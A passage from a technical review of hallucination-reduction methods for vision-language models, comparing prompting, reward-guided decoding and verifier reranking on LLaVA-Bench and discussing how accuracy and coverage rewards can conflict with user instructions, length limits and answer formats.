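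Mañas and colleagues conclude that prompting is not a very effective way to reduce hallucination. Their results support this for one wording on two models, but a shorter request might have done better on Llama. They also note that guidance can be combined with prompting, but they test each one alone in their comparison. Guidance with thirty candidates took about eleven times as long as greedy decoding, so some users might prefer a modest gain from a better prompt.

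The experiment shows that guidance can control a chosen property, here the balance between accuracy and coverage. It doesn't show that guided models follow instructions better in general, and the coverage reward can work against an instruction because its formula doesn't include what the user asked.

Suppose a user asks for only the pedestrians in a street scene, and the detector finds a person, a car, a bus and a building. A caption that mentions only the person gets a coverage reward of 0.25, while one that names everything gets 1.0. If both have an accuracy reward of 0.9, their total scores at $w = 0.5$ are 0.575 and 0.95, so the program would choose the caption that ignores the instruction.

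The accuracy reward takes the instruction as input, but its training pairs mainly contrast answers with and without hallucinations, so they provide little signal about whether an answer stays on the requested subject.

### What LLaVA-Bench adds

LLaVA-Bench's open-ended questions give some evidence about a wider range of requests. Qian and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this type define the task loosely, so a model may score higher by giving a more accurate, fuller or better written answer without meeting exact requirements.

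Bendre and colleagues used the benchmark's 60 questions to compare ordinary sampling, sampling with the plausibility constraint and greedy decoding:

| Model | Sampling | Sampling with the constraint | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.1 | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.3 | 77.1 | 79.3 |

Greedy decoding scored highest on all three models, as it did on captions. The comparison includes no contrastive method, so it measures how much random sampling lowers scores but can't show whether contrastive decoding helps or harms answers to open questions. The gap of 3 to 10 points between greedy decoding and sampling is large enough to make an ineffective contrastive method look helpful when the baseline uses sampling.

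The constraint's contribution is less certain. It recovered 6.7 of the 9.7 points that separate sampling from greedy decoding on Qwen2.5-VL, but only 0.6 of 6.0 on LLaVA-1.5. The researchers also measured each answer's overlap with the greedy answer, defined as the number of distinct tokens the two shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The constraint raised this overlap by similar amounts on both models, from 0.34 to 0.41 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.37 to 0.43 on Qwen2.5-VL.

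It is odd that the scores improved by such different amounts when the changes in wording were so similar. Chance may explain part of the difference, because there are only 60 questions and a single model scored the answers. A second judge, or several runs of the sampled conditions, would show how stable the ranking is.

### Choosing among sixteen answers

*VL-GenRM* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested reranking on LLaVA-Bench. Its verifier generates a critique of an answer, then outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the answer is high quality.

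Some of the bad answers used for training were errors collected from a weaker model and checked with object detectors. Others were good answers with the objects changed. In one example, a description of a zebra becomes a description of a deer, with nearly all the other wording unchanged. A scorer can't tell such a pair apart by length or style, which removes some of the shortcuts found in other preference data. But it learns from these pairs only to notice false objects, not broken word limits or missing parts of an answer.

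The researchers sampled 16 answers per question and compared four scorers: an ordinary reward model, a verifier that outputs yes or no without a critique, their verifier with critiques, and the same verifier after further training on its own critiques. The scores for a single answer can be calculated from the changes they report.

| Model writing the answers | One answer | Ordinary reward model | Yes/no verifier | Verifier with critiques | After further training |
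|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 78.2 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 78.0 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| Average change | – | −1.8 | −0.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

The ordinary reward model and the simple verifier made the answers worse on two of the three models. Similarly, in the earlier finding, a reward model trained on POVID lowered InternVL2-8B's score on the same benchmark. Critiques avoided these losses, but their average gain was below one point. Both simpler scorers did better than VL-GenRM on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the paper describes VL-GenRM as consistently better.

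The paper doesn't give enough evidence to support differences this small. It doesn't name the judge that graded the answers, and it reports no confidence intervals. Reranking with the ordinary reward model lowered LLaVA-Next-8B's score by 4.7 points, which is harder to dismiss as chance, but the benchmark is small.

Better detection of hallucinations may not improve answers overall if the scorer also gets worse at judging other answers. VLRewardBench, a separate test, measures how often a scorer prefers the better of two answers. For scorers built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the simple verifier with VL-GenRM raised accuracy on hallucination pairs from 68.9% to 82.4% but lowered accuracy on pairs about general instructions from 63.9% to 54.6%.

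The fall is about 17 of the 183 general pairs, and both figures rose on a four-billion-parameter InternVL model. Still, the Qwen result shows that training a scorer to detect false objects can make it worse at recognising which answer serves the user better, so it makes sense to test a verifier on both kinds of pair before choosing it for reranking.

### Saying less than the user asked for

Naming fewer objects lowers a caption's error rate but can leave part of the request unanswered. Suppose a user asks a model to name five things on a kitchen counter. One answer names five, four of which are there, and another names only two, both correct. A scorer that penalises only false objects ranks the shorter answer higher, although the longer one comes closer to fulfilling the request.

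Selection can favour short answers even when the scorer ignores length. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is error-free 77% of the time, and one with ten claims 60% of the time. A program that selects for error-free answers will therefore choose short ones disproportionately often. Selecting sentence by sentence similarly favours vague sentences, because they give the scorer less to reject.

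Caption length alone isn't enough to tell whether a model has left things out. With all the weight on the accuracy reward, guided LLaVA-1.5 captions were longer than greedy ones but had lower recall. On SmolVLM-2, which was also asked for detail, guided captions were 8% shorter and recall fell from 70.2% to 68.0%. When the rewards had equal weight, SmolVLM-2's captions were shorter still, but recall fell only to 69.9%.

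The averages hide differences between individual captions. For the photograph of an otter beside two frisbees, greedy decoding called the animal a brown bear but correctly named the frisbees. Guidance with all the weight on accuracy identified the otter but called the frisbees "circular objects", which is accurate but less useful than "frisbees" and does not fully meet a request for detail.

For the hillside photograph, the guided caption correctly included the river and a boat but left out the terraced steps. The paper counts "staircase" in the greedy decoding caption for the same photograph as a hallucination but treats "steps" in another caption as correct, so readers may struggle to tell an error from a different choice of word.

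The coverage reward shows that omissions can be penalised, but the penalty has to depend on the request. Zhang and colleagues took a step towards this when creating their training critiques. They told the critic to count a missing object as an error if it was important to the scene, and to accept missing background objects unless the prompt made them relevant. By that rule, leaving out the bus would be acceptable in a description of pedestrians but wrong in an answer about public transport.

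Object recall can't separate the objects a user asked for from the rest because it gives equal credit for every annotated object. A better test would list the things each user asked for and count how many the answer supplies correctly. MIA-Bench's category for required mentions could be a starting point.

### Length limits and answer formats

Guidance can also make a model break instructions that have nothing to do with the image. Suppose a user asks for two sentences, and after the second the model has a 95% chance of stopping. With ordinary sampling, it breaks the limit 5% of the time. If guided decoding samples thirty candidates at that point, there is a 79% chance that at least one continues. A coverage reward scores a continuation that mentions a new detected object above stopping, so guided decoding will choose that continuation and can break the limit most of the time.

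A simple safeguard would be to check candidates for word counts, required keywords and similar constraints before scoring them. The rule-based checks in MM-IFEval-Pro could do this, and the visual scorer would then choose only among the answers that passed. A sentence-level search would also have to stop once the caption reached its length limit. Testing would be needed to see whether enough accurate candidates remain.

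Output format affects how an answer is scored as well as the answer itself. Xiao and colleagues describe cases in which a model solves the problem, but the test's software marks it wrong because it can't extract the result from the way it is written. Zheng and Kurban's results on TextVQA raised the same concern.

After training on explicit formats and other constraints, Qwen3-VL-8B's scores rose from 62.6% to 64.0% on MMMU and from 40.7% to 42.1% on MathVision. Xiao and colleagues attribute part of such gains to more reliable extraction. But InternVL3.5-8B's average across the nine ability scores fell slightly, from 63.7% to 63.4%, although they claim it improved on both science and document tasks.

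Their training data for questions about charts handles this problem well. One program checks whether the answer has the requested wrapper, such as "Answer:" before the number. Another extracts the number and compares it with the correct value at the requested precision. If the correct value is 12.7, an answer of "12.5" can pass the format check and fail the accuracy check. But the accuracy check also relies on the wrapper to find the number, so a correct number without it would fail both checks. A test of guided decoding would need to find the number even when the format is wrong, or it would count some formatting mistakes as misreadings of the chart.
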